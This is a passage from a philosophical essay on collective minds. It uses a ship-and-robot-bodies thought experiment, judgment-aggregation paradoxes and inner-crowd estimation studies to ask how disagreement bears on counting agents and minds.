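A stored answer can therefore be an opinion even if nobody has examined it. The man with the chimney knocked out his fireplace because of what he believed, and he later blamed himself for believing it. But we could infer little from his opinion about what he would have concluded if he had stopped to think. When one person's cached opinion conflicts with another's fresh one, they disagree, because nobody could coherently hold both opinions, though a short conversation might resolve the disagreement.

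### Five ways to handle a conflict

Suppose the ship stores a claim and a body stores its negation. Schwitzgebel and Herrmann list five things a group mind could do once it detects the conflict.

The collective mind could resolve the conflict by replacing the body's belief with the ship's. This makes sense if the body got its information from the ship over a noisy link, or if the ship knows more. The body's stored beliefs then work much like a computer's cache, which favours counting ship and body as one agent but does not prove it. A hypnotist who could rewrite a man's beliefs at will would not become one agent with him, because the man would still have aims that the rewriting could frustrate. We would need to know whether the body also has aims that correction by the ship could frustrate.

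The system could instead let the body's opinion override the ship's, which makes sense if the ship mostly stores what the bodies report. If a body corrects the ship only about things in front of the body, this is like a woman seeing her keys on the table and no longer believing they are in her coat. If the bodies overrode the ship on every subject, the ship would no longer form opinions and would only keep a shared record of theirs. We would then leave the ship out when counting agents, but we would still have to decide whether the bodies were one agent or 200.

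If several bodies have relevant information, they could vote, and the winning answer could replace the losing one in every store. Unlike an outvoted judge, who keeps her opinion and may publish a dissent, an outvoted body would lose its opinion. The vote would leave the bodies more alike than judges are, which makes them look more like one agent, but it may also leave them less rational. In the retrial case, each judge was consistent although the majority's answers contradicted one another. If three robots voted as those judges did and then copied the results, each would acquire a contradiction that none of them had before.

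A compromise would have both sides record something like "50% likely", or give more weight to whichever unit was better placed to know. Separate people split the difference too, so this says little about the number of agents. It is also a bad way to treat a cached opinion. Suppose that the ship told five bodies that a bridge was safe with credence 0.9, and has since seen new evidence and lowered its own credence to 0.1. An equal average of the six stores gives

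(0.1 + 5 × 0.9) / 6 = 4.6 / 6 ≈ 0.77

The five bodies have no evidence of their own. Their numbers are copies of the ship's earlier estimate, so the average includes that estimate five times, along with the better one that replaced it.

Finally, the system could keep both answers and mark them as conflicting. The mark matters because any conclusion follows from a contradiction in standard logic, so the system has to avoid reasoning from both answers together. Bendaña and Mandelbaum describe a human counterpart, in which someone who notices a clash moves one belief to another fragment, where she is less likely to use it. They also allow that two fragments might synchronise while each keeps its own contents, and later diverge again.

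A system that marks a conflict has to represent its parts as disagreeing. Schwitzgebel and Nelson imagine a system that represents 75% of one platoon's cognition as taking a field to be 70% blue, and 25% as taking it to be 60% blue. They suggest the system might feel this as ambivalence. That would be some reason to count the whole system as one mind, but each robot in their example is also a mind, so the system would be a further mind in addition to the robots.

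### A bridge, five bodies and three endings

Suppose the 200 bodies are exploring a river valley, and the ship has told them all that the only bridge is safe. At noon the ship studies pictures of the flooded banks, concludes that the bridge is unsafe and tells 195 of the bodies. The other five are in a gorge with no signal, and they keep walking towards the bridge. At three o'clock they come back into contact.

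Between noon and three, the five disagree with everyone else and nobody knows it. The conflict could have serious results, since the bridge might collapse under them at one o'clock. What kind of conflict it is depends on what happens when they reconnect.

In one ending, the ship sends its new answer and the five adopt it. Their only reason for holding the old answer was that the ship had given it to them, and the ship has now withdrawn it. The conflict lasted only as long as the gap in the signal, and a better aerial would have prevented it. Similarly, if a woman moves a dentist's appointment from Tuesday and corrects the kitchen calendar but forgets her diary, nobody would say the old entry belongs to a second woman who disagrees with her about the date.

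In another ending, the five have already crossed the bridge with heavy packs, and they report that it did not move. The ship's credence that the bridge was safe had been 0.1, or odds of 1 to 9. Suppose that it thinks this report is 27 times as likely if the bridge is safe as if it is not. Its new odds are

1:9 × 27:1 = 27:9 = 3:1

so its credence rises to 0.75. Once the five have seen the pictures of the flood, they can do the same calculation and reach the same figure. Here the ship and the bodies had different evidence, and pooling it left them nothing to argue about. If the ship had followed a rule that it always wins, it might have overwritten the five stores before reading them and lost the evidence.

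In the last ending, the ship sends its pictures, the five send the full record of their crossing, and each side reviews what the other sent. The ship still believes the bridge is unsafe and the five still believe it is safe, so a missing message can't explain the difference. Perhaps the ship gives more weight to what floods usually do to bridges, and the five to how firm this one felt. (Under Aumann's theorem, ideal reasoners who began with the same probabilities and had common knowledge of each other's conclusions could not keep disagreeing.) This is the only ending with a standing disagreement, meaning one that remains after both sides have detected it and shared what they know.

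To disagree, the five must also have taken in what the ship shared. A robot with a faulty memory chip might keep "the bridge is safe" through a hundred transmissions without disagreeing with the ship's evidence, because it would never have considered that evidence. The people who read about the warehouse fire also fell short of disagreement. They had taken in the correction, but many apparently failed to notice that it conflicted with their own answers.

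Even a standing disagreement doesn't make the five bodies separate agents. The geologist torn between her science and her faith has all the relevant information in one head, and she may go on believing both. But the five bodies' opinion depends on their own assessment of the evidence, so it matters whether they act on that opinion. If they record their objection and take the long way round with the others, all 200 bodies are still acting on the ship's answer. If they refuse and start leading others across, some of the bodies are acting on a view that the ship has rejected.

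### A body that never reconnects

A conflict doesn't become a standing disagreement just by lasting a long time. Suppose that a landslide seals one body in the gorge and cuts off its signal, and the body goes on believing for 30 years that the bridge is safe. Neither side has found out about the conflict, so neither has tried to resolve it. If the signal came back, the body might adopt the ship's answer at once, or it might study the evidence and keep its own. There would be a standing disagreement only in the second case, and it would begin when the body decided to keep its answer.

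Real cases can fall between an out-of-date copy and a disagreement. Hiroo Onoda, a Japanese soldier, held out in the Philippine jungle until 1974 because he believed the Second World War was still going on. At first he hadn't heard that it was over. Later he found leaflets announcing the surrender and decided they were an enemy trick. From then on his belief was more than an out-of-date copy, because he had looked at contrary evidence and rejected it. But he had not had a full exchange with anyone he trusted, and he gave up when his former commander came to the island and relieved him of duty.

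The body in the gorge might well become a separate agent during its 30 years alone, because it would form new plans from its own experience and nothing on the ship would influence what it did. If Schwitzgebel and Nelson are right that connection comes in degrees, there may be no particular day on which this happened. The disagreement about the bridge would be irrelevant, since a body that was cut off for just as long but agreed with the ship about everything would have an equally good claim to be a separate agent.

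### When memory is partly rebuilt

The stores discussed so far return whatever somebody put in them. Schwitzgebel and Herrmann think human memory is different, because people partly rebuild a memory each time they recall it. The psychologist Frederic Bartlett found that when people retell a story over time, it becomes simpler and more stereotyped. Elizabeth Loftus showed that people who see a car crash and later hear it described as high-speed may remember broken glass that wasn't there.

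If a group mind remembers in this way, the ship and a body may rebuild the same event from different background knowledge. Suppose both have a rough trace of how the bridge looked on Monday, and somebody asks whether the planks were wet. The body has since crossed the bridge in the rain and remembers the planks as wet. The ship has been reading weather reports and remembers the planks as dry. Neither used an outdated answer, because neither had any answer until somebody asked. Schwitzgebel and Herrmann suggest that conflict between memories might then become the norm. If so, we should expect a mind with many bodies to contain many conflicts even if it is a single agent.

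Reconstruction also makes the bodies' evidence less independent than it looks. A robot looking at a flower may at first represent it as a typical member of its species and correct the details only slowly. Similarly, five bodies who already think a bridge is safe may mistake a crack for a scratch. Their report that the bridge is sound may partly repeat the opinion the ship held that morning, so it would be wrong to treat the report as 27 times as likely if the bridge is safe as if it is unsafe.

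New information can also alter memories of what someone used to think. Bendaña and Mandelbaum describe a study in which people learned a list of 20 everyday objects and later a second list. When the experimenters reminded them of the first list before teaching them the second, they later recalled many objects from the second list as part of the first, but did not misplace objects from the first list in the same way. Other studies have found that people who change an attitude tend to think they held the new one all along. If the robots were like this, the five that adopted the ship's answer at three o'clock might sincerely report that they had never trusted the bridge. The ship would need a log of what was in each store at the time to find out whether its bodies had disagreed that afternoon.

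## How much must the parts agree to count as one?

If the ship checked such a log, it would probably find that its bodies had agreed about most things and disagreed about a few. It isn't clear how much agreement would make them one agent, because members can partly agree in different ways. They can agree on some questions and not on others, they can have credences that are close but not equal, or one of them can accept the group's answer while its own impression remains different.

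### Ways to agree in part

The simplest way to measure how far two members disagree is to list some questions and count the answers that differ (List, Egré and Dietrich 2026, *Supervaluationism about vagueness and indeterminacy*). The result depends on which questions are listed. In the retrial case, Judge A found fault only with the evidence and Judge B only with the confession, so they agreed on one question out of three, that there should be a retrial. If we also ask whether there was at least one fault and whether there were both faults, they agree on these too, and their agreement rises from 33% to 60%, though neither has changed her mind.

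The gap between two bodies' credences can also be a poor guide to whether they will act alike. Suppose each robot body crosses a bridge only if its credence that the bridge is safe is at least 0.8. Two bodies with credences of 0.79 and 0.81 nearly agree, but only the second crosses. Two bodies with credences of 0.1 and 0.7 are much further apart, but neither crosses.

Schwitzgebel's blog post *Possible Architectures of Group Minds* (2016) gives an example in which members can accept a verdict that doesn't match their own impressions. Ten humanoid bodies that belong to a group mind step into a meadow of similar-looking flowers. Eight smell roses and two smell daffodils. The group might impose one answer on all ten, as the ship might overwrite its bodies' stores, or it might let the two keep their own impression. Each of the two would then think something like "it smells of daffodils to me,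 but the group says roses".

Such a body might act independently, announcing that the flowers are daffodils and picking one for the daffodil-loving Queen of Mars. A more deferential body would give its own nose no more weight than any other body's and would treat the flowers as roses.

The post compares this with the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which arrowheads at the ends of two equal lines make them look unequal. The lines still look unequal to someone who has measured them and knows they are equal. Similarly, a body that smells daffodils might keep smelling them even though it knows the group has settled on roses. A body could also know that its own sensors had registered daffodils and still experience the smell of roses.

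### Inclination and belief

The deferential body keeps what the philosophy paper *Six Roles for Inclination* calls an inclination, the judgment someone reaches by assessing the evidence on a question for herself, setting aside what others think. Suppose you work out a maths problem and get 3, but the answer at the back of the book is 4. You check your work twice and still get 3. You now believe the answer is 4, because the book is probably right, but you are still inclined towards 3.

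Two people can have the same credences and still differ in inclination. The paper imagines two equally good logicians, Ash and Jet, working on the same problem. Ash concludes that a claim is true and Jet that it is false. When they learn that they disagree, each moves to a credence of 1/2. They would now accept the same bets, but Ash can still argue for the claim and Jet against it. If Jet learned that Ash had only guessed, he would return to his own answer.

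A group may do better if its members keep their inclinations. In another of the paper's examples, a team of five answers logic problems by majority vote. Its star, Violet, is right 90% of the time and each of the others 75% of the time, and their errors are independent. If everybody copies Violet, the team is right 90% of the time. If they all vote for their own answers, the team is right when Violet and at least two others are right, or when she is wrong and at least three others are right. The chance of this is about

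(0.9 × 0.949) + (0.1 × 0.738) ≈ 0.93

The advantage disappears if the others tend to make mistakes on the same problems as Violet. If they don't, a collective mind that erased every impression that differed from its verdict would lose information it could have used next time.

The deferential body's inclination does not show that it is a separate agent, since one person doing a maths problem can be inclined towards one answer and believe another. To apply the definition of inclination, we must also already know who counts as "other people". If the ten bodies are ten agents, the eight reports of roses are other people's opinions. If they are one agent, the reports are more like what it smells with its other noses, and the daffodil impression is its judgment from a fifth of its evidence. *Six Roles for Inclination* allows that a person has countless judgments from part of her evidence, such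 as her judgment when she sets aside everything she learned on Tuesdays, but nobody would posit a separate agent for each of them.

### Why a threshold fails

Suppose we ask the members of a collective 20 unconnected yes-or-no questions and count any two members as one agent if they agree on at least 85% of the questions. Member B differs from member A on two questions, and member C differs from B on two others. A and B then count as one agent, and so do B and C, but A and C do not, because they agree on only 80%.

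| | Questions they disagree on | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 2 | 18/20 = 90% |
| B and C | 2 | 18/20 = 90% |
| A and C | 4 | 16/20 = 80% |

By this rule, A is one with B, and B is one with C, but A is not one with C. That is impossible if being one with someone means being the same agent. For example, if the mayor is the baker and the baker is your neighbour, then the mayor is your neighbour.

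Lowering the threshold to 80% would let A and C count as one. But a fourth member who differs from C on two further questions would agree with A on only 70%. If we keep adding members this way, each agrees with the next on 90% of the questions, but the eleventh disagrees with A about everything. So the same problem arises for any threshold above zero and up to 90%. If each member differs from the next on only one question, it arises for any threshold up to 95%.

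Complete agreement is the only safe standard for these 20 questions, but it doesn't work for counting agents. It would count two strangers as one agent if they happened to give the same 20 answers, and it would count the ten bodies in the meadow as more than one agent because of a smell.

We could instead count everyone in an unbroken chain as one agent. A and the eleventh member would then be one agent despite agreeing on nothing. Whether two members counted as one agent would also depend on who stood between them. At the original threshold of 85%, A and C would go from one agent to two if B died, even though neither of them had changed.

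A better idea is to compare each member with the group's view. Among A, B and C, the majority gives B's answer to every question, because A and C are each outvoted where they differ from B. A and C therefore each agree with the group on 90% of the questions and B agrees on all of them, so all three pass. List and colleagues describe a method that produces the same group view by choosing the answers with the smallest total distance from the members' answers. The total is 2 + 0 + 2 = 4 for B's answers and 0 + 2 + 4 = 6 for A's.

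We have to know who belongs to the group before we can work out its view. A stranger in another country might agree with a court on everything, while a judge on that court might dissent half the time. If agreement determined membership, the stranger would be a better member than the judge.

Members may also need very little agreement to act together. Schwitzgebel and Nelson imagine that robot A1 and the orbiting computer, Aleph, each rank four flowers that A1 might pick. A1 prefers flower 1, then 3, then 4, then 2. Aleph prefers flower 2, then 3, then 4, then 1. They agree on only one of the six possible pairs, both preferring flower 3 to flower 4. But both rank flower 3 second, so the system might settle on it as a compromise.

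### When disagreements line up

The pattern of disagreement can matter more than the amount. The majority in the retrial case contradicted itself by finding no fault of either kind and still ordering a retrial. Suppose that three other judges hear the same appeal and vote as follows:

| | Inadmissible evidence? | Forced confession? | Retrial? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge D | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Judge E | Yes | No | Yes |
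| Judge F | No | No | No |
| Majority | Yes | No | Yes |

This majority is consistent, since it finds one fault and orders a retrial because of it. Yet the new judges agree no more than the old ones did. Both courts split two to one on every question. If we count the questions on which each pair of judges disagrees, the total is 2 + 2 + 2 = 6 for the old court and 1 + 2 + 3 = 6 for the new one. Judges D and F disagree on every question, which no two judges on the old court did.

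List calls the new court's pattern unidimensional alignment. Members are aligned if we can line them up so that, on every question, all those who say yes are on one side of all those who say no. D, E and F are aligned in that order. On each question, the larger camp fills more than half the row, starting from one end, so it always includes the middle member. The majority's answers therefore match hers, and they are consistent if hers are. With an even number of members, the majority accepts whatever the middle two both accept, and has no opinion only where the vote is tied.

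The judges in the original case can't form such a row. A is the only one who finds the evidence inadmissible, B the only one who thinks the confession was forced, and C the only one who opposes a retrial. Whichever judge stood in the middle would disagree with the judges on both sides of her about the question on which she is alone.

List and colleagues describe another pattern that prevents contradiction. The answers "no inadmissible evidence", "no forced confession" and "retrial" can't all be true, but any two of them can. Any two majorities share at least one member, so if two answers each have majority support, at least one judge gives both. If no judge gives both answers in one of the pairs, the three answers can't all have majority support. No judge on the new court gives both "no inadmissible evidence" and "retrial", whereas on the old court every pair had a judge who gave both.

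Members may line up because they agree on what the dispute is about. In List's example, the members of a group accept that their views run from most liberal to most conservative, and each proposal has a point on that scale where support turns into opposition. D, E and F may similarly differ only in how strict they are about mistakes at trial. A group of robots could line up because they have different estimates of one quantity. If three robots judge a river to be one, two and three metres deep, they will line up on every question of the form "Is it deeper than this?"

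But List and colleagues call alignment "a very demanding condition", and see no reason to expect it when members disagree for several different reasons. A group can also be consistent without it. Suppose one of three bodies is wrong about the bridge, another about the flowers and the third about the weather. No single row will fit all three questions, but the majority can't contradict itself, because the questions are unconnected. List's result extends to such cases by allowing a different row for each subject.

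Alignment makes it easier for a group to have a consistent view, but it weakens one reason for thinking that the group has a mind of its own. The company in Pettit's example judged that it should give up a pay rise, although none of its workers thought so. An aligned group with an odd number of members can't reach a judgment that all its members reject by majority vote, because all its opinions are those of the member in the middle. Alignment by itself also doesn't make a group act on its view.

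### From 201 minds to one

Schwitzgebel and Nelson count minds by how closely their parts are connected, whether or not the parts agree. They argue that this method won't always give an exact number.

Schwitzgebel and Nelson ask us to imagine a series of systems. In the first, Aleph and the 200 robots exchange thin signals, and each has to do a good deal of processing before a signal can affect its opinions or behaviour. This system has 201 minds. In the last, the signals are fast and rich and directly reach the centres that control thought and movement. It is then more or less arbitrary whether a piece of processing happens in Aleph or in a robot, and there is one mind spread over 201 places. We could get from the first system to the last by adding one small connection at a time. If there is always an exact number of minds, a single extra connection must change that number at some point.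 Schwitzgebel and Nelson find this implausible and conclude that some systems in between have no definite number of minds.

A threshold of connection would avoid the contradiction that a threshold of agreement produces. Each step in the series is a different version of the whole system, so version 5,000 could have 201 minds and version 5,001 could have one. But it is hard to explain why the line should fall there.

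The argument assumes that the number of minds depends on how the system works, not on how many bodies it has. It also assumes that a boundary that seems vague has no exact location. Some philosophers think an exact number of hairs separates bald people from the rest, although nobody can know what it is. They could likewise say that 201 minds become one at an exact degree of connection that nobody can know.

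One reply is that gradual changes can have sudden effects. Water cools gradually and then freezes, and a beam bends a little more with each added weight and then snaps. Perhaps one more connection would similarly cause a sudden change in how the whole system perceives, remembers and acts. Schwitzgebel and Nelson accept that this could happen in some systems. But it would rule out borderline cases only if it happened in every possible system of this kind, at exactly the point where the number of minds changes. They see no reason to expect that, and even in nature, sudden changes usually turn out to have intermediate stages.

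Another reply is that experience has sharp boundaries even if the processes behind it do not. Either there is something it is like to be robot A1 or there isn't, and it is hard to see what could come in between. On this view, which Schwitzgebel and Nelson call Discrete Phenomenal Realism, we could always count streams of experience in whole numbers.

They answer that two systems could then be almost identical in how they work, what they do and what they report, even though one had 201 streams of experience and the other had one. The system would not report suddenly feeling whole if the crucial connection were added, or splitting into pieces if it were removed.

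They also describe minds that mostly overlap. Suppose 200 robots do nearly all their thinking in a shared box. The box gives rise to 999,999 experiences, and each robot's own circuits add one more, such as a faint circle at the edge of one robot's vision or a faint square at the edge of another's. Then someone flips a switch that turns off these 200 extra experiences. If 200 minds become one, a barely noticeable change has removed 199 minds, and flipping the switch back restores them. If there are still 200 minds, they now have exactly the same experiences, produced by the same circuits, and it is hard to say what makes them 200.

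Someone who thinks there is always a definite number of minds could accept that a tiny change sometimes makes a large difference to the count. If two halves of a cloth are joined by one thread, cutting that thread turns one piece into two. But the thread is made of fibres, and when some have broken and the rest are giving way, it may be unclear whether there is one piece or two. To rule out borderline cases, they need a reason to think that minds never divide gradually like this.

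### Partly shared experience

Schwitzgebel and Nelson take the argument further in *When Counting Conscious Subjects, the Result Needn't Always Be a Determinate Whole Number* (2025). They now define a conscious subject as a bundle of experiences that occur together, such as the warmth of tea, the taste of cake and a childhood memory. They distinguish two ways a count of subjects could fail to be a whole number. It could be indeterminate, so that neither "one" nor "two" is definitely right, or it could have a definite fractional value, though they admit it isn't obvious what would make something exactly 0.8 of a subject.

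One possibility they discuss has the same form as the threshold example. The warmth might occur together with the taste, and the taste with the memory, but not the warmth with the memory, which would make two overlapping bundles. If two brains had a million experiences each and shared only the faint sound of a distant motor, it would be natural to count two subjects. It would be natural to count one very slightly divided subject if they shared a million experiences and differed only by a green dot in one and a red dot in the other. If the brains slowly fused, the first case would turn into the second, and somewhere in the middle neither count would be clearly right.

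Philosophers such as Barry Dainton and Tim Bayne have objected that we can't imagine what such partly joined experience would be like. Schwitzgebel and Nelson reply that requiring us to imagine it is contradictory, because imagining the warmth, the taste and the memory in a single act would join them all, and in the example they are not all joined. This is a good answer to the objection, but it doesn't show that partly joined experience is possible. That still depends on what produces consciousness. For example, integrated information theory, a mathematical theory of consciousness, always gives a whole number of subjects, although Schwitzgebel and Nelson think it does so by drawing implausibly sharp lines.

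Luke Roelofs has described a similar series in which two brains are joined one neural connection at a time. He avoids a sudden jump in the number of subjects in a different way, by holding that every collection of things is a conscious subject. On this view, the two brains already made up a third subject before they were connected, so the number need not change as they join. But this works only if we accept that a teapot and the moon also make up a conscious subject.

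It is easier to accept that the number of agents can be indeterminate, because something can be an agent without having any experience. Suppose that robot A1 and Aleph each form plans for A1's body. If Aleph's plan never prevails, A1 is acting on its own goals, and if Aleph's plan always prevails, A1 is more like one of Aleph's limbs. But Aleph's plan might prevail only some of the time, and there is no obvious percentage at which A1 stops being an agent in its own right.

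How much the parts disagree does not tell us where a system belongs in the series. The 201 separate minds at the start might agree about everything because they came from the same factory and had looked at the same fields, and the single mind at the end might be as torn as the woman who can't decide whether her brother lied. Adding connections often reduces disagreement by spreading information, but can also create it, as when a robot that has never thought about flowers receives two conflicting reports about them.

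### Disagreement as ambivalence

If each robot has a mind and the whole system has one too, Schwitzgebel and Nelson suggest that the larger mind could find out what it thinks by having the robots talk to each other. These messages would be both communication between the robots and introspection by the larger mind, which might feel the robots' disagreement as ambivalence.

*Possible Architectures of Group Minds* describes a group with 200 bodies in a meadow, each smelling only one kind of flower. It allows that the group's stream of experience might be a compromise, 80% roses and 20% daffodils. The group would then feel torn although none of its members did. There might be 201 streams of experience (one for each body and one for the group), or only one, or 200 that were partly separate and hard to count.

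For this to be ambivalence, the whole has to do more than record the split. A polling company that finds 80% of people favour a new road and 20% oppose it isn't itself ambivalent about the road. The larger mind would need to have both impressions available when deciding what to do, so that the smell of daffodils made it hesitate before sending a body to pick a rose.

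## Is disagreeing with yourself worth as much as disagreeing with someone else?

If two robots smell daffodils and eight smell roses, the larger mind should hesitate according to how strong the two minority impressions are as evidence. A report of daffodils from a stranger with an equally good nose would give it a reason to check the flowers again. The same report from one of its own noses may be weaker evidence. If so, the difference might help us work out whether a nose belongs to the larger mind or to someone else.

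The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of two students, Janice and Danny, who are about equally good at maths. When their homework answers have differed, each has been right 40% of the time, and both have been wrong the other 20%. So when Danny learns that Janice has a different answer, his confidence in his own should fall to about 40%, unless he has some advantage on this problem, such as having spent longer on it.

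A disagreement shows that there is an error, whether it is within one person or between two. If Danny works through a problem twice and gets 12 and then 15, at least one answer is wrong, just as it would be if Janice had got the 15. But matching answers are better evidence when they come from two people. If Danny has misunderstood the method, he will probably make the same mistake twice, so getting 12 again tells him little. Janice may have misunderstood it too, but she is less likely to have done so in the same way.

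### Asking the same person twice

Psychologists have measured how much a second opinion from the same person is worth. Leslie (2021) describes an early study in which John Ridley Stroop had people rank identical-looking objects by weight, then come back and repeat the task, in some cases up to 50 times. A person's average ranking was more accurate than her individual ones.

Edward Vul and Harold Pashler tested the idea in *Measuring the Crowd Within* (2008). They asked eight questions with percentages for answers, such as what share of the world's airports are in the United States, and then, without warning, asked participants for a second, different guess. Of the participants, 255 gave it immediately and 173 gave it three weeks later. Steegen, Dewitte and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Measuring the crowd within again* (2014) with psychology students in Leuven, 471 of whom guessed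 again immediately and 140 after three weeks. They published their plan before collecting data.

Both teams measured accuracy by squaring the distance between each guess and the truth, and then averaging over the questions, so lower numbers are better:

| | First guess | Second guess | Average of the two | Improvement on first guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vul and Pashler, immediately | 555 | 638 | 508 | 8% |
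| Vul and Pashler, after three weeks | 542 | 610 | 447 | 18% |
| Steegen and colleagues, immediately | 589 | 615 | 541 | 8% |
| Steegen and colleagues, after three weeks | 517 | 589 | 467 | 10% |

Averaging two guesses helps most when one is too high and the other too low. About 32% of the world's airports are in the United States. Someone who guesses 20% and then 40% has squared errors of 144 and 64, but the average, 30%, has a squared error of only 4. If she guesses 10% and then 20%, her squared errors are 484 and 144, and the average, 15%, has a squared error of 289. That is worse than her second guess, but she had no way to know which guess was better.

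Vul and Pashler estimated that asking yourself again immediately gains you about a tenth as much as asking somebody else, and waiting three weeks before asking again gains you about a third as much. The benefit of waiting is less certain than the benefit of averaging. In the Leuven experiment, waiting did not significantly increase the average's improvement over the first guess, but it did increase its improvement over the second. Vul and Pashler's data show the opposite pattern.

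Much larger samples come from a Dutch casino chain, which ran a guessing competition in the last seven weeks of 2013, 2014 and 2015. Visitors guessed how many small objects were in a plastic container shaped like a champagne glass, and the closest guessers shared €100,000. *The Wisdom of the Inner Crowd in Three Large Natural Experiments* (van Dolder and van den Assem, 2018) analysed nearly 1.2 million guesses. Each year, about 60,000 people guessed more than once.

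When players entered two guesses at the same time, averaging them reduced the squared error by 16–18% compared with the typical error of the separate guesses. When the guesses were more than five weeks apart, averaging reduced it by about 30%. The correlation between the two guesses also fell from over 0.8 to about 0.5, and they were more often on opposite sides of the truth. But the players chose when to guess and were free to discuss the competition, so the delay may not explain the whole difference.

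Even so, additional guesses from the same person soon added little. Van Dolder and van den Assem calculated that averaging infinitely many guesses from one person would be only as good as averaging single guesses from about 1.6 to 2.1 people. Some of that benefit came from players getting better at the task. Without this improvement, the figure was about 1.5, and even unlimited time between guesses would raise it only to between 1.75 and 2.

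### Imagining someone who disagrees

A person might do better if she changes her point of view before guessing again. In *The Wisdom of Many in One Mind*, Herzog and Hertwig (2009) proposed dialectical bootstrapping, in which a person bases her second guess on different assumptions from her first. Van de Calseyde and Efendić (2022), in *Taking a Disagreeing Perspective Improves the Accuracy of People’s Quantitative Estimates*, asked people to answer as someone they often disagree with would. In five preregistered experiments with 6,425 adults in the United States and Britain, averaging this answer with the person's own gave more accurate estimates than averaging two ordinary guesses. They write in Behavioral Scientist's *Tap into the Wisdom of Your ‘Inner Crowd’* that imagining a friend who usually agrees did no better than guessing again.

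*Drawing Generalizable Conclusions From Multilevel Models*, a commentary on this work, argues that the apparent benefit came from the statistical method. The original analysis did not allow for the possibility that the instruction helps on some questions but not others. If it does, a good result may depend on which questions the researchers happened to choose, and adding more participants would not solve the problem.

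*Disagreeing Perspectives Enhance Inner-Crowd Wisdom for Difficult (but Not Easy) Questions* (2025) reports three further preregistered experiments, with 2,884 participants, which support the narrower claim that the technique helps on difficult questions and does harm on easier ones. A more distant second guess could move the average toward the right answer or away from it. Suppose someone guesses 12% and her imagined opponent guesses 52%, which average to 32%. That is right if the question is what share of the world's airports are in the United States. But if the question is how large the United States is compared with the Pacific Ocean, the answer is about 6%, so her first guess was closer.

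*From inner diversity to outer crowds*, a preprint that reanalyses data from several such studies, compares the accuracy of a crowd's first and second guesses. Simply asking people to guess again barely changed the crowd's error. Asking them to take a disagreeing perspective spread their guesses out but didn't make the crowd more accurate on average. These results are compatible with the finding that averaging one person's two guesses helps, because the preprint compares the two rounds and doesn't combine them. But they suggest that people can imagine a different answer without adding much information.

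### Counting independent voices

A second guess from the same person is worth less because her errors are correlated. Van Dolder and van den Assem divide each error into three parts:

error = error that everyone shares + personal bias + random noise

In 2015, for example, the typical guess was 86% too high. Averaging can't remove an error that everyone shares, however many people guess. Averaging over enough people removes a personal bias, such as a tendency to underestimate the depth of containers, but averaging one person's guesses doesn't. Both kinds of averaging remove random noise.

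In the casino data, personal bias varied about twice as much as noise. If noise has a variance of 1, personal bias has a variance of 2, and guesses from different people have a total variance of 3. One person's guesses have a variance of only 1, because her bias is the same each time. A player who used the spread of her own guesses to judge how wrong she might be would therefore see only a third of the variance found among different people's guesses.

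We can calculate how many independent opinions a set of correlated ones is worth. Suppose that there are n opinions of equal quality, that each has an error variance of v, and that the errors of any two have a correlation of r. The variance of their average is v × (1 + (n − 1)r) / n. The average of m independent opinions has a variance of v / m. If we set these equal and solve for m, we get

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

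Applied to 200 opinions, the formula gives:

| Correlation of errors | Effective number |
|---|---|
| 0 | 200 |
| 0.1 | 9.6 |
| 0.5 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 1 |

Even a small correlation means that most opinions in a large group add little. As n grows, the effective number of opinions approaches 1/r, so with a correlation of 0.1, even a million robots would be worth no more than ten independent ones. For the casino players, the correlation between one person's errors, excluding the error everybody shared, is 2 / (2 + 1) = 2/3. This gives a limit of 1.5, which matches the estimate for guesses without any improvement.

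The effective number counts independent opinions, not agents, and one agent can have many independent opinions. So 200 robots that are worth only two independent opinions are not necessarily only two minds. Suppose a surveyor measures the width of a field 200 times, and her only errors come from small random movements of her hand. Her errors are uncorrelated, so her measurements are worth 200 independent opinions, but she is still one surveyor. Herzog and Hertwig (2014), in *Harnessing the Wisdom of the Inner Crowd*, similarly describe an ideal condition in which one person's inner crowd can be as powerful as a real one.

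A group of separate agents can also provide only one independent opinion. Suppose 200 travellers read the same misprinted timetable and all conclude that their train leaves at 9.15. Their errors are perfectly correlated, so their 200 opinions are worth no more as evidence than one. They are still separate agents, because they have different reasons for travelling, and when they find that the train has gone, some will go home and others will look for a bus.

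The number also depends on the question. The same 200 travellers who count as one person when they guess about the train might make nearly independent errors when they guess the weight of a suitcase, though there are 200 of them in both cases. The number can also exceed the number of people. If two people's errors have a correlation of −0.5, because one tends to guess high when the other guesses low, the formula gives 2 / (1 − 0.5) = 4. *Promoting Erroneous Divergent Opinions Increases the Wisdom of Crowds* describes a way to use this effect, which is to give half of a crowd a very low number to think about before they guess and the other half a very high one. The two halves then make errors in opposite directions, which partly cancel without anyone being added to the crowd.

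A high correlation between opinions may still be useful, because it suggests that they have a common source. We can then ask whether that source is a shared memory, which might help to unite an agent, or something anyone can read, such as a timetable on a station wall.

### Later selves as experts

Averaging gives a person's earlier and later guesses equal weight. Evnine (2005), in *Containing Multitudes*, argues that we normally give our later opinions priority, and that this makes a person resemble a certain kind of group.

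The members of such a group take one another as experts. For Evnine, to take someone as an expert is to be disposed to believe whatever she believes within her field. More precisely, A takes B as an expert on a claim when

A's credence in the claim, supposing that B's credence is x, = x

His example is a version of the game in which children whisper a message along a line. Suppose the children want to work out what the first child said. Each should trust anyone nearer the start of the line, even over a neighbour with better hearing, because each whisper may distort the message. The game has many experts, ranked by their place in the line.

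A person over time also has many experts, if we replace B with A's own later self. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen calls this principle Reflection. If the woman supposes in January that by March her credence that her brother lied will be 1/3, then her January credence, on that supposition, should already be 1/3. Evnine's reason is that later selves usually have more information and have had more time to think. There are exceptions, such as when a hypnotist makes your later self believe you are made of glass. Evnine replies that these don't count against the principle, because the supposition itself gives you a reason not to trust that belief. You also wouldn't defer to an astronomer about something she had been hypnotised to believe.

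Evnine goes further and argues that to be a person at all, something must expect its beliefs to improve to some extent. People study, investigate and make plans because they expect to know better later. Someone who can't trust her later self has to constrain that self from outside, as Ulysses did when he had his crew tie him to the mast before they sailed past the Sirens. Evnine thinks that the more often this happens in a life, the harder it is to see that life as the life of a single person.

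He infers that persons are groups to the extent that they have this structure. The group's members are the person at different times, so he is not claiming that several people share her body at once. He also says the parallel matters more than whether we use the word "group".

The experiments on repeated guesses show when deferring to a later self makes sense. In all four groups in the table above, second guesses were worse than first guesses, so participants would have been wrong to treat their later selves as experts. They had presumably learned little about airports between guesses, and the researchers had told them to give a different answer. The casino players' guesses, however, tended to improve. This fits Evnine's explanation that later selves deserve trust because they have learned something, not merely because they come later.

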